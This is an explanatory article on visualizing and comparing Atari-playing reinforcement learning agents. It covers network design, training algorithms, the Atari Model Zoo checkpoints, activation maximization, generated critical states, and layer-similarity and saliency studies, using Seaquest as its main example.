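# Generating inputs to visualize Atari agents: activation maximization, model comparisons and critical states

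## Atari agents, their networks and two ways to generate inputs for them

An Atari agent is a program that has learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, using only the screen image and the score. Since the mid-2010s, most of these agents have been neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts its weights according to the points that follow. The network has no written rules of play to inspect, but one can watch it play and guess what it has learned, or infer this from generated inputs. These inputs are either images that strongly activate some part of the network or game situations in which its outputs take an extreme value. Interpreting them takes some care, because an image that strongly activates an output neuron may show a promising situation for one agent and a hopeless one for another, depending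 on how each was trained.

### The game environment and the observation

Researchers usually run these agents in the Arcade Learning Environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes this software, which puts a common interface around Stella, an open-source Atari 2600 emulator, so that every game takes the same form. At each step the agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, sends back one of 18 joystick actions, and gets a reward, typically the change in score since the previous frame. An episode runs from the reset to the end of the game. Researchers can also save the emulator's state and restore it later to continue play from that moment.

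The Atari console had no source of random numbers. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that each game therefore starts in the same state, and an agent can score well by memorizing one good sequence of actions. To prevent this, they recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose.

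Atari agents work on a processed version of the screen, and Machado and colleagues describe the usual steps. Each action the agent chooses repeats for several frames, commonly four, which leaves fewer decisions to learn. Two successive frames are merged into one, because some games drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of 1970s televisions to hide the gap. The program then stacks the latest picture with a few earlier ones, since a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving. In the standard format, this stack, called the observation, holds four grayscale pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. With actions repeated for four frames, the oldest and newest pictures are about a fifth of a second apart at the console's 60 frames per second, and the network has no access to anything older that has left no trace on the screen.

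The observation therefore contains less information than the state of the game, which is strictly the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory. Writers on these agents often call both the "state", but the difference matters when generating observations.

### Policy, state value and Q-value

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. To judge a policy one needs the return, the sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

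G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In the standard definitions, given in *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), the state value v(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with good Q-values needs no separate policy, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value.

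The reward scale and the discount factor both affect what these numbers mean. DQN, the best-known Atari agent, replaces each reward by its sign, so gains of 10 and 400 points both count as 1. Its Q-value is then closer to a discounted count of scoring events than to a forecast of the score. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 decisions away still counts for more than a third of its size. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) uses γ = 0.95 for its Atari agents, which reduces the same reward to about half a percent of its size. A very low value under that setting means that little good happens soon, but the game isn't necessarily lost.

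### The standard network

The network introduced with DQN in 2015 became the common design. It has three convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer and the output neurons. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the input and compute a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the distance between successive positions. Each position of each filter corresponds to one unit, and all the units of a filter share the same weights, so a filter that responds to a shape responds to it anywhere on the screen.

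| Layer | Filter size | Stride | Units per filter | Input pixels that one unit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 |
| Second convolutional | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 |
| Third convolutional | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 |
| Fully connected | none | none | none | 84 × 84 (all) |

The receptive fields in the last column follow from the filter sizes and strides. A first-layer unit covers 8 pixels on a side, and neighbouring units start 4 pixels apart. A second-layer unit takes input from four of them along each side, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. Neighbouring second-layer units start 8 pixels apart, because the stride of 2 doubles the earlier step of 4. A third-layer unit takes input from three of those along each side and covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels. Every unit also spans all four pictures in the stack, so a first-layer filter has 8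 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights and can respond to movement or blinking as well as to shape.

Even the deepest convolutional units therefore cover only about 18 percent of the frame. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and must surface for air. If a unit's patch contains the submarine near the surface, the oxygen gauge at the bottom of the screen is outside that patch, and only the fully connected layer can combine information about the two. Because a third-layer unit's activation depends only on one 36-pixel square, anything outside that square in an image made to excite the unit is not evidence about it.

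### Seven training algorithms and their output neurons

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) presents the Atari Zoo, a public collection of agents trained with seven algorithms, all built on this design. The agents differ mostly in how their weights were produced and in their last layers.

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict Q-values, and each of its output neurons gives the Q-value of one action. After each action, the algorithm draws random steps from the last million steps of play and moves the network's prediction for each one towards a target. The target is the reward plus the discounted highest Q-value of the next state, as estimated by an older copy of the network.

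Rainbow, by Hessel and colleagues, combines six improvements to DQN in one agent. They include replaying surprising steps more often and using several future rewards to form the target. The most important one here is that the network outputs a probability distribution over possible returns for each action, instead of a single expected return.

Ape-X is a DQN variant that collects experience in parallel. In the zoo's version, 384 copies of the agent play at once, and the learner trains mostly on the steps where its current predictions are least accurate. The network's last layers split into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for the advantage of each action over the others. Their sum is a Q-value for each action, as in DQN.

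A2C learns a policy directly, along with an estimate of the state value. It raises the probability of an action that turns out better than the value estimate predicted, and lowers it if the action turns out worse. The network has one output neuron for each action and one for the state value, and it converts the action outputs into probabilities.

IMPALA has the same kind of outputs and learns in much the same way, but many copies of the agent play (25 in the zoo) while a central learner updates the weights. The copies therefore always play with slightly outdated weights, and the learner reweights their experience to correct for this.

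Evolution strategies (ES) adds random noise to the network's weights many times, lets each altered network play, and shifts the weights toward the alterations that scored better. It does not compare predictions with rewards at each step. Each output neuron gives a score for one action, but training does not tie that score to an amount of future reward.

The genetic algorithm (GA) keeps a population of networks, 1,000 in the zoo. In each generation, it selects the 20 best as parents and makes new networks by copying a parent and changing its weights slightly at random. As in ES, the networks' output neurons give action scores with no unit.

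The meaning of an image that maximizes an output neuron therefore depends on the kind of agent. For DQN and Ape-X, it shows an input for which the network predicts a large return after an action. For A2C and IMPALA, it shows an input for which the policy strongly prefers an action. This may happen even when the outlook is poor, for example when the agent has only one way out of a bad position. For ES and GA, a high score means little unless one compares it with the scores of the other actions on the same input.

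Rainbow needs the most caution because it predicts a distribution over returns for each action, an idea from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. It divides the range from −10 to 10 into 51 possible returns, 0.4 apart, and has one output for each pairing of an action with a return, so a game that uses all 18 actions needs 918 outputs. For any one action, the 51 probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of each return times its probability is the ordinary Q-value. A certain return of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8 therefore have the same Q-value but different distributions. The spread of a distribution describes the randomness of play, not how unsure the network is about the game, as Bellemare, Dabney and Munos state explicitly.

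Such and colleagues generated an image for the first output neuron of a DQN agent and of a Rainbow agent, both trained on Seaquest. In the DQN agent, that neuron is the Q-value of the first action in the list, so maximizing it means looking for a state in which that action has a high expected return. In Rainbow, it corresponds to the lowest return on the scale, −10, so maximizing it in effect means looking for a low-reward situation, which is nearly the opposite. The Rainbow image may also be unlike anything in the agent's experience. Seaquest never deducts points, so a return of −10 cannot occur, and training should have pushed its probability toward zero on every real frame.

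### Saliency, preferred inputs and extreme states

People who ask what an agent "looks at" may have any of three questions in mind, and Seaquest can illustrate them all.

Saliency methods try to show which pixels in a particular frame mattered for the agent's choice. Some compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and related methods blur or cover parts of the frame and record the effect. When Rupprecht and colleagues computed saliency maps for random Seaquest frames, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and on nearby enemies. A saliency map needs a frame to start from, so it gives no information about frames that nobody supplied. The reliability of these methods is also in doubt, since the same paper cites work in which they produced believable maps even for networks with random weights.

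One can instead start from a neuron and ask which input it responds to most. Such and colleagues watched the activations of an Ape-X agent as it played Seaquest and found a third-layer neuron whose strongest activity follows the submarine around the screen. Generating an input that maximizes a neuron's activation requires no recorded frames, and the resulting pattern may not appear in any frame.

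The remaining question is about the agent as a whole: in which situations does it predict the worst possible future, or rate one action far above another? The answer has to be a realistic game state, so a map of important pixels or the preferred pattern of a single neuron does not help. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of play or a single action. In this classification, saliency explains a single action, while a collection of extreme states helps explain the policy.

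### Two ways to generate inputs

Activation maximization synthesizes an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. It starts from four frames of random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the neuron's output. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats this many times. Without regularization, the procedure often produces a fooling example, an image that excites the neuron strongly but resembles nothing from the game. Researchers therefore add regularization, such as small random shifts of the image or a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. How much this helps with Atari agents is in dispute. Such and colleagues obtained some images with recognizable features, but Rupprecht and colleagues tried the usual forms of regularization on a DQN agent and still got fooling examples.

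The second method uses a generator, a model that turns a list of 100 numbers into a game frame. Rupprecht and colleagues train it on 10,000 frames recorded from the agent's own play. They then search over these lists, the latent space, rather than over pixels, until the generated frame gives the agent's outputs a chosen property, such as a very low Q-value even for the best action. The target function measures this property. Because every candidate frame comes from the generator, the search tends to stay close to plausible frames, and a person can judge whether the agent's outputs make sense for them.

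Rollouts, recorded stretches of the agent's play, consist of real frames and seem simpler to use, but they contain only the situations the agent's own policy leads it into. In a game that always starts the same way, this may be a narrow selection. Dangerous moments can be rare, and someone has to pick them out by eye. Rupprecht and colleagues noticed from a handful of generated states that something was wrong with how their Seaquest agent handled oxygen. They concede that they could have found the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but with much more effort. They also argue that a generator can produce situations missing from the recording, which matters more for an application like driving, where nobody can list every encounter beforehand.

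A researcher cannot continue the game from a generated frame, because it consists only of pixels, with no console memory. The game may also be unable to produce such a frame. With a recorded frame, a researcher can save the emulator's state and play on from there to see whether the submarine really does suffocate.

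## Choosing trained agents and comparing what they learned

A generated input is evidence about one network, so researchers must first choose which network to study. Most download agents that someone else trained, because training their own takes so long. According to the notes to *pretrained atari agents*, a collection from the cybersecurity company Bitdefender, one DQN-style training run takes a little over a week, and the usual protocol of three runs on each of 60 games requires 180 such runs. The conclusions researchers can draw from downloaded agents depend on which algorithms the collection covers and when in training its makers saved the weights.

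### The Atari Zoo and its checkpoints

Such and colleagues built the Atari Zoo to compare algorithms. It covers 55 games, with at least three separately trained networks for every algorithm and game. They trained the A2C, IMPALA, Ape-X, ES and GA networks themselves, and took the DQN and Rainbow networks from *Dopamine* (2018), a Google research framework that came with trained models. They let each saved network play for 2,500 steps and stored the frames, the observations, the console's memory and the activity of the hidden layers, so researchers can answer some questions without new computation.

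Such and colleagues saved checkpoints, copies of the weights at chosen points in training, for the five algorithms they trained. Each kind of checkpoint keeps a different factor equal across the algorithms.

| Checkpoint | Equal between algorithms | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No learning yet | What did training change in the weights? |
| After 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours | Time on the clock | How far does an algorithm get in a day's work? |
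| After 400 million and 1 billion frames | Amount of play | How much does an algorithm learn from the same experience? |
| At human-level score | Skill | Do equally good agents play or represent the game differently? |
| End of training | Nothing | What does the algorithm produce in the end? |

Comparing checkpoints after equal training hours can rank algorithms differently than comparing them after equal numbers of frames. The Zoo's Ape-X runs used 384 copies of the agent to collect play and its A2C runs used 20, so after six hours the two have probably seen very different numbers of frames. The A2C runs also stopped at 400 million frames, so a comparison at a billion frames has to leave A2C out.

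Comparisons of what networks have learned should use agents with equal scores. Suppose a neuron in a final Rainbow network responds to Seaquest's oxygen gauge and no neuron in a final DQN network does. Rainbow's training algorithm might favour such a neuron. But Rainbow usually outscores DQN, and an agent that survives longer sees the gauge run low more often, so any algorithm that played equally well might have learned the same thing. Comparing final models leaves both explanations open, while comparing agents at the same score makes the second much less likely.

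The Zoo cannot do this for DQN and Rainbow, because Dopamine had released only their final models. This gap is awkward because Such and colleagues made their synthesized inputs with these two algorithms. Matching human-level checkpoints also limits the comparison to games in which both algorithms reached human level.

Three runs is also a small sample. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured how much agents from the OpenAI Baselines code vary, and argued that researchers should report a trained agent's scores as a distribution because a single summary number is unsound. The Zoo's A2C code derives from the same package. Having few runs is a bigger problem when comparing algorithms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing average scores over five runs gave a false positive more than half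 the time on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows very little play per game. The Zoo's agents trained for much longer, so that error rate does not directly apply to them. Still, a difference that appears in three runs of one game should be large before anyone relies on it.

### Which collections are usable now

It is uncertain whether the Zoo, published at the IJCAI conference as *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such and colleagues, 2019), still works. Its entry in the software index SrcLog, *atari-model-zoo*, has figures up to March 2025 and gives an address for copying the code, but doesn't show whether the code runs or the trained networks can still be downloaded. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2022) listed the Zoo among other sources on the page for their later collection, *Atari Agents*, and added that the availability of the Zoo's agents "is not clear at the moment". Anyone planning a study around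 the Zoo would do well to try the downloads first, and can expect some work to run the models, which were stored as frozen TensorFlow graphs in 2018.

The largest alternative is Bitdefender's collection, which the company advertises as over 25,000 agents on 60 games. That number counts checkpoints from 500 training runs, with 51 checkpoints per run. Of those 51, 20 come from the last tenth of training and only 10 from the first half, so the collection is better suited to studying how much an agent still changes late in training than to studying early learning. All the agents are value-based: two versions of DQN, a variant called Munchausen-DQN, and C51, the distributional method that Rainbow incorporates. Researchers therefore can't use them to repeat the Zoo's comparison of gradient training and evolution.

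Bitdefender trained some of its agents with an older Atari library and dropped about half of those models because the current library does not support all of the older game files. It tested the agents for the remaining 28 games on the current library and reports that they perform as expected. It also used two training protocols, which differ in how they add randomness to the game and how they treat the loss of a life, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

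Smaller sets add to these options. Gogianu and colleagues list a set of Rainbow checkpoints by Kai Arulkumaran and agents for seven Atari games in the model zoo of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used code library. *Sparse model parameters on 10 Atari games* offers DQN networks and networks trained offline on recorded play, each in a full version and in versions with most weights removed. Farama's *Atari* contains recordings instead of networks, with ten full episodes for each of 57 games, played by agents from the CleanRL library. Its raw images could be used to train a generator or as a common set of observations for several networks.

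### Noise in the observations and in the weights

Many of the Zoo's comparisons are about behaviour, meaning how well an agent scores and which states it reaches. They don't show how the network uses the screen image to choose an action.

Changing a game's rules means rewriting its machine code, so Such and colleagues instead added random noise of increasing strength to the agent's observations in 13 games. They recorded how far the score fell, averaged over three runs. The algorithms that search for a policy directly lost a smaller share of their noise-free scores than the value-based ones.

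The value-based agents, however, started from higher scores. As an invented example, suppose noise lowers a weak agent's score from 600 to 500 and a strong agent's from 10,000 to 5,000. The weak agent keeps 83 percent of its score and the strong one only half, yet the strong agent still scores ten times as much. An agent with a crude routine may also need little information from the screen, in which case noise would barely lower its score. Such and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to repeat the test with the human-level checkpoints. DQN and Rainbow have none, so Ape-X would be the only value-based algorithm in the repeated test.

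They also added noise to the weights to test whether training had found a narrow solution, one where a small random change ruins the play. They disturbed only the convolutional layers, which have the same architecture in every agent. They expected the evolved networks to hold up best, since ES and GA train by making random changes to the weights, but found no clear overall trend. The two policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, degraded somewhat less than the rest.

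### Recognizing an algorithm from its frames

If algorithms differ in style of play, the screens they produce should differ too. For each game, Such and colleagues trained a small image classifier to name the algorithm from a single frame, using about 2,500 frames per model and keeping 20 percent of the frames for testing. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of frames assigned to an algorithm that really came from it) with recall (the share of an algorithm's frames that the classifier found):

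F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, averaged over algorithms, ranged from 0.73 on Atlantis to 0.96 on five games, including Asterix and Venture. Random guessing among six or seven algorithms would score about 0.15. On Seaquest the average was 0.88, and most errors confused A2C, ES and GA with one another.

High values like these don't necessarily mean that the agents have distinct styles. Most games display the score in the frame, so a classifier can partly tell a good agent from a bad one without recognizing any style. Such and colleagues describe the test set only as a fifth of the frames, so frames from one episode may have been in both the training and test sets. The classifier could then succeed by recognizing the episode. The 0.96 on Venture is also odd as evidence of distinct styles, because DQN and A2C often failed to learn that game.

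### A common map of game states

A classifier measures how different two sets of frames are, but not where they differ. To see where, researchers often record an agent's hidden-layer activity at every frame and use the t-SNE algorithm to map the frames onto a plane, placing frames with similar activity close together. Such and colleagues made these maps for individual Seaquest agents. One cluster in an Ape-X agent's map contains the moments when the submarine surfaces and refills its oxygen, while one in an A2C agent's map contains the moments when the oxygen runs out.

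Maps of two networks' activity cannot be overlaid, because the 17th neuron of one network does not correspond to the 17th neuron of another. The console's 1,024 bits of memory, however, mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. Such and colleagues therefore reduced the memory contents from all available runs to 50 dimensions and applied t-SNE to all of them together.

On the resulting Seaquest map, A2C and ES cover largely the same area and Ape-X occupies a different one. The overlap is informative because t-SNE tends to keep neighbours together, but the width of a gap between two groups means little. Users can click on a point to see the game frame behind it and check what a region of the map contains.

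### The Seaquest agents that run out of oxygen

Videos of the agents explain both the classifier's errors and the map. All three runs each of A2C, ES and GA learned the same way of playing Seaquest. The submarine dives to the bottom and stays there shooting fish, never surfacing, so the game ends when its oxygen runs out. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learned more elaborate play that includes surfacing for air.

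Such and colleagues suggest that algorithms that search greedily for a better policy tend to get stuck in such solutions, and that learning the value of each action in each state can avoid this. A plausible explanation is that fish give points at once, while surfacing gives up points for a while and raises the score only by making the game longer. Surfacing slightly more often may therefore lower the score before it raises it, and a search that follows immediate improvement will reject the change.

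Nine runs had the same outcome, so the random seed is unlikely to explain it. The proposed explanation is less certain than the observation because it rests on one game, the value-based algorithms also differ from the others in how they store and reuse experience, and A2C also learns to estimate state values, though not action values. IMPALA, the Zoo's other policy-gradient algorithm, is not listed among the diving agents, so the result may not apply to policy-gradient methods in general.

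The diving behaviour also affects what generated inputs can show. An agent that never surfaces never encounters a refilled tank, so a generator trained on its recorded play would have no example of one to imitate. The low-oxygen states that Rupprecht and colleagues generated exposed a weakness in their Seaquest agent too.

### What the first-layer filters look like

Agents that play alike can still differ internally. The first convolutional layer is the easiest place to look, because its weights apply directly to pixels and can be viewed as small images. In networks trained on photographs, first-layer filters nearly always include sharp edge detectors. Such and colleagues found similar but less crisp filters in some of the gradient-trained Atari agents, and they suggest that Atari screens may be too simple to require sharp ones. The ES and GA agents had less regular-looking filters, even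 in games where they scored competitively.

One likely reason that ES and GA produce irregular filters is that they change every weight by independent random amounts. In gradient training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel values it multiplies. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so neighbouring weights tend to change together and form smooth patterns. If this explanation is right, the irregular filters don't imply that evolved agents process the game's images very differently.

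An agent's skill also affects how its filters look. In Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked close to random. A reader who saw only these filters might conclude that gradient training produces no structure.

Such and colleagues also measured how the size of the weights varies across the four frames in the observation. They averaged the absolute weights for each frame and divided by the value for the newest frame. In A2C, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, weights on the older frames were smaller. ES and GA showed no clear preference. Weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights, could in principle cause this pattern, but ES also used this type of penalty and did not show it. Such and colleagues think the rewards may depend more on the present frame, but they did not test this.

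For DQN, they compared this measure with independent evidence from Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, who used information theory in 2016 to identify eight games in which DQN's choices depend on older frames. Six of those eight were among the twelve games with the largest relative weights on past frames. About two would be expected by chance, given the 49 games that Dann and colleagues studied. The size of the weights therefore gives some indication of memory use, but it is a rough guide. A filter can detect movement with modest weights of opposite sign on two successive frames, and movement may matter a great deal for play.

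In Seaquest, A2C, ES and GA agents all sink to the bottom of the sea and run out of air. Yet A2C, which is trained with gradients, has filters that favour the most recent frame, while ES and GA have irregular filters with no such preference. Similar play is therefore poor evidence that agents have similar networks.

### Finding the neuron that follows the submarine

Such and colleagues examined deeper layers with activation movies, which show the activity of every neuron next to the running game. They used one of these movies to find the Ape-X neuron that follows the submarine in Seaquest. This neuron is strictly a filter, with 49 units in a 7 by 7 grid. A bright spot moves across the grid as the submarine moves across the screen.

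A person watching hundreds of flickering squares can easily see patterns that aren't there, so they checked the impression with a second tool, the patch finder. It works as follows:

1. Feed the network the observations from its own recorded play and store the filter's grid of activations for each one.
2. Sort the observations by the highest activation in each grid, and note which unit produced it.
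3. Work out which pixels that unit covers, and mark them on the observation.

The third step is to calculate which pixels the unit covers. Neighbouring third-layer units start 8 pixels apart and each covers 36 by 36 pixels, so the unit in row 2 and column 5 of the grid, counting from zero, covers pixel rows 16 to 51 and columns 40 to 75. The patches that excited the submarine neuron most did contain the submarine. Uber's own account of the project, *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), adds a third check, in which an input synthesized to excite the neuron was a field of blobs resembling submarines.

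The patch finder also found two notable first-layer filters in a Rainbow agent. One always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, which may help later layers locate other objects. The other responded to things that blink, which in Seaquest include the oxygen meter when it runs low and the submarine just before it runs out of air. No single neuron that followed the submarine was found in the ES and GA networks, where the activity seemed more spread out. This last finding was judged by eye, not measured, and the evolved Seaquest agents were poor players, so their lack of skill could explain it as well as the training method.

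The evidence for the submarine neuron is stronger than for most neurons, because three tools agree on it. A randomly placed patch would often miss the submarine, so it is unlikely to be chance that several of the strongest patches contain it, unless they all come from the same few seconds of play. But the patch finder shows only the neuron's strongest responses to frames from the agent's own play. Such and colleagues also did not report switching the neuron off to see whether the agent plays worse, so we don't know how much the agent relies on it.

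### Measuring the similarity of whole layers

Inspecting one neuron at a time doesn't show how similar two networks are overall. Later work compares entire layers, and the most recent of it suggests that behaviour and representation are harder to separate than the Zoo's results imply. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical treatment of when separately trained networks represent their inputs similarly, agreement between reinforcement learning agents trained from different seeds can depend on the policies they learned. This makes sense for Atari, where an agent's play determines which frames it trains on. In Seaquest, an agent that learns to surface will train on frames that an agent that stays underwater never sees. The paper also proposes replay, the reuse of stored experience, as a possible way to make the agreement more reliable.

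A common measure of similarity between two layers is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Feed n observations to both networks and write the activations into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per observation and one column per neuron. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same up to a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The order of the neurons plays no part, which solves the problem of the 17th neuron.

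The order of the observations does matter, and *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents for a set of randomly generated games, documents what happens when researchers ignore this. Row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input. Otherwise the number reflects accidental alignment, such as both rows coming from the same moment of an episode. Even for randomly shuffled rows the expected value is above zero:

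expected CKA = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. With 1,024 observations, chance gives a similarity of about 0.02 when both layers have a ratio of 20, and about 0.10 when both have a ratio of 100. A layer with more varied activity therefore looks more similar to any other layer. In one of the study's games, the raw similarity for one type of network was 3.44 times that for another, but dividing each by its chance level reduced the factor to 1.14.

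The Zoo's stored hidden-layer activity comes from each agent's own play, so the rows for two agents do not correspond to the same observations. Computing CKA between a DQN and an A2C agent therefore requires running both networks on a shared set of observations. The choice of observations also matters, because frames from the diving A2C agent would cover a narrow range of situations, some of them unfamiliar to Ape-X.

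#### Hidden layers of value-based and policy-gradient agents

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) used a related approach to compare DQN with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm that is not in the Zoo. They fed many states to each network and computed the similarity of its activity for every pair of states to find which pairs it treats as alike.

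They tested two ways in which a pair of states can be equivalent. In the simpler one, the best action is the same in both states. The other, an MDP homomorphism, means that one state is a relabelled version of the other. Take a grid of two by two cells with the goal in the top right corner. From the top left cell the agent should move right, and from the bottom right cell it should move up, but apart from the names of the directions the two situations are identical. Formally there is a relabelling g of states and actions that leaves the rewards and the transition probabilities P unchanged:

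P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on a maze with six successive choices, using identical networks up to the output layers. Both algorithms solved the maze. DQN's hidden activity was similar for states that are relabelled versions of each other and much less similar for states that only share the best action. PPO showed the opposite pattern. Only 5 percent of the pairs that share the best action are also relabelled versions of each other, so the overlap between the two kinds of pair should matter little for PPO's result.

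DQN and PPO differ in both their learning objective and their training data, since DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO from its current play. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from current play like PPO. On a smaller maze, Deep SARSA organized states as DQN did. This is good evidence that the objective causes the difference in how DQN and PPO organize states, at least in mazes.

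The evidence for Atari is more limited. For Pong, Halvagal and colleagues used DQN and PPO agents from the Stable-Baselines3 collection and treated a screen and its top-to-bottom mirror image as equivalent. DQN's activity was only slightly more similar for mirrored pairs than for random ones, and PPO grouped states by action only near the end of the network. They also trained agents on one Atari game and then another, and found that DQN gained more from the first game than PPO did. Each condition had only three runs, and the largest changes were losses in Pong. DQN lost half its Pong score after training on Space Invaders, and PPO's average fell from 2.1 points to below zero after training on either of the other two games. DQN and PPO also had different baseline scores, 11.8 and 2.1 points in Pong, so the comparison again confuses skill with representation. Halvagal and colleagues describe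 the link between representation and transfer as a correlation.

#### Which objects the agents rely on

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured which parts of the screen drive an agent's output. They trained ten agents with each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a distributional variant of DQN, on four Atari games. They computed saliency maps for a fixed set of 50 frames per game and added up the saliency that fell on each object, such as the ball or the paddle. This gave each agent a profile showing each object's share of the saliency. Because every agent received the same frames, differences between profiles come from the agents' weights.

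The profiles separated clearly by algorithm in all four games, with values between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 percent of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN and about 20 percent in A2C and PPO. Skill does not account for this difference, because QR-DQN scored about as much as A2C and PPO, although DQN scored about half as much as the other three.

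Saliency methods have often been misleading when untested, but Beylier and colleagues tested this result by changing the colour of the bricks. The scores of DQN and QR-DQN collapsed almost to zero, while A2C and PPO were nearly unaffected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above, which altered a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any algorithm. Three other saliency methods also assigned heavy weight to the bricks.

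Beylier and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. Halvagal and colleagues found that the way of collecting data mattered little. Both results can be true, because Beylier's concerns which objects influence the output and Halvagal's concerns how the hidden layers arrange whole states. Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same agents.

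Which agents are more robust also differs between studies. PPO held up better than DQN when the bricks changed colour, DQN held up better when Halvagal and colleagues rotated the observations, and in the Zoo the value-based agents lost a larger share of their score to random noise. An algorithm's rank depends on the disturbance, so a claim that one kind of agent is more robust needs to specify the disturbance.

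*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers more than 25,000 combinations of agent and task, by Halvagal and colleagues' count. It measures six general properties of the hidden layers, such as how many neurons are active at once, and includes Rainbow agents on Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. It mainly compares additional training objectives for the same kind of agent, to see which properties help when the task changes, so it is less useful for understanding how the algorithms themselves differ.

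## Synthesizing an input that excites a chosen neuron

The patch finder finds the patches of recorded frames that excite a neuron most, but it does not show which part of a patch matters. A patch with the submarine in it also contains water, perhaps a fish and a strip of seabed. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, gives the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, which doesn't reveal whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. Activation maximization avoids this problem by building the image from noise, so a shape appears only because it raised the neuron's output or because a regularizer favoured it.

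### Choosing the unit

The researcher first chooses which number to maximize. In a convolutional layer, this can be the output of one unit or the average output of a whole filter. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that describes much of the current method, reports maximizing a whole filter for most of its images.

In the Atari network, maximizing a whole filter instead of a single unit lets the synthesized image fill more of the screen. A third-layer unit depends only on a 36-by-36-pixel square, so pixels outside that square keep their initial noise unless a penalty clears them. The filter's 49 units together cover the whole frame, and maximizing their average tends to repeat one pattern across the screen.

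It also matters whether the search maximizes the neuron's value before or after the final nonlinear step. The Atari network's hidden layers use rectified units, which turn any negative value into zero. If a neuron's output is zero for the starting noise, small changes to the pixels leave it at zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who introduced activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, maximized the neuron's summed input, before the nonlinear step. Their networks used a different kind of unit, but maximizing the summed input solves the problem for rectified units.

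### The objective, the update and the stopping rule

Let x be the observation and a(x) the activation of the chosen unit. The search looks for

x* = the x that maximizes a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is the regularization penalty, a number that grows as the image becomes less plausible. Starting from four frames of random noise, the program uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes weight changes during training, to find how much the activation would change with each pixel. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change instead:

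xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here t is the step number, and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes that the researcher sets by trial. The middle term changes each pixel to raise the activation, and the last term changes it to lower the penalty. Instead of using an explicit penalty, some programs blur the image slightly before every step, which has a similar effect.

After each step, the program must also keep the pixels within a permitted range. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, note that this matters most for networks without normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. The standard Atari network has no such layers. Doubling every pixel doubles a first-layer filter's response, apart from a constant, so without a limit the search could keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

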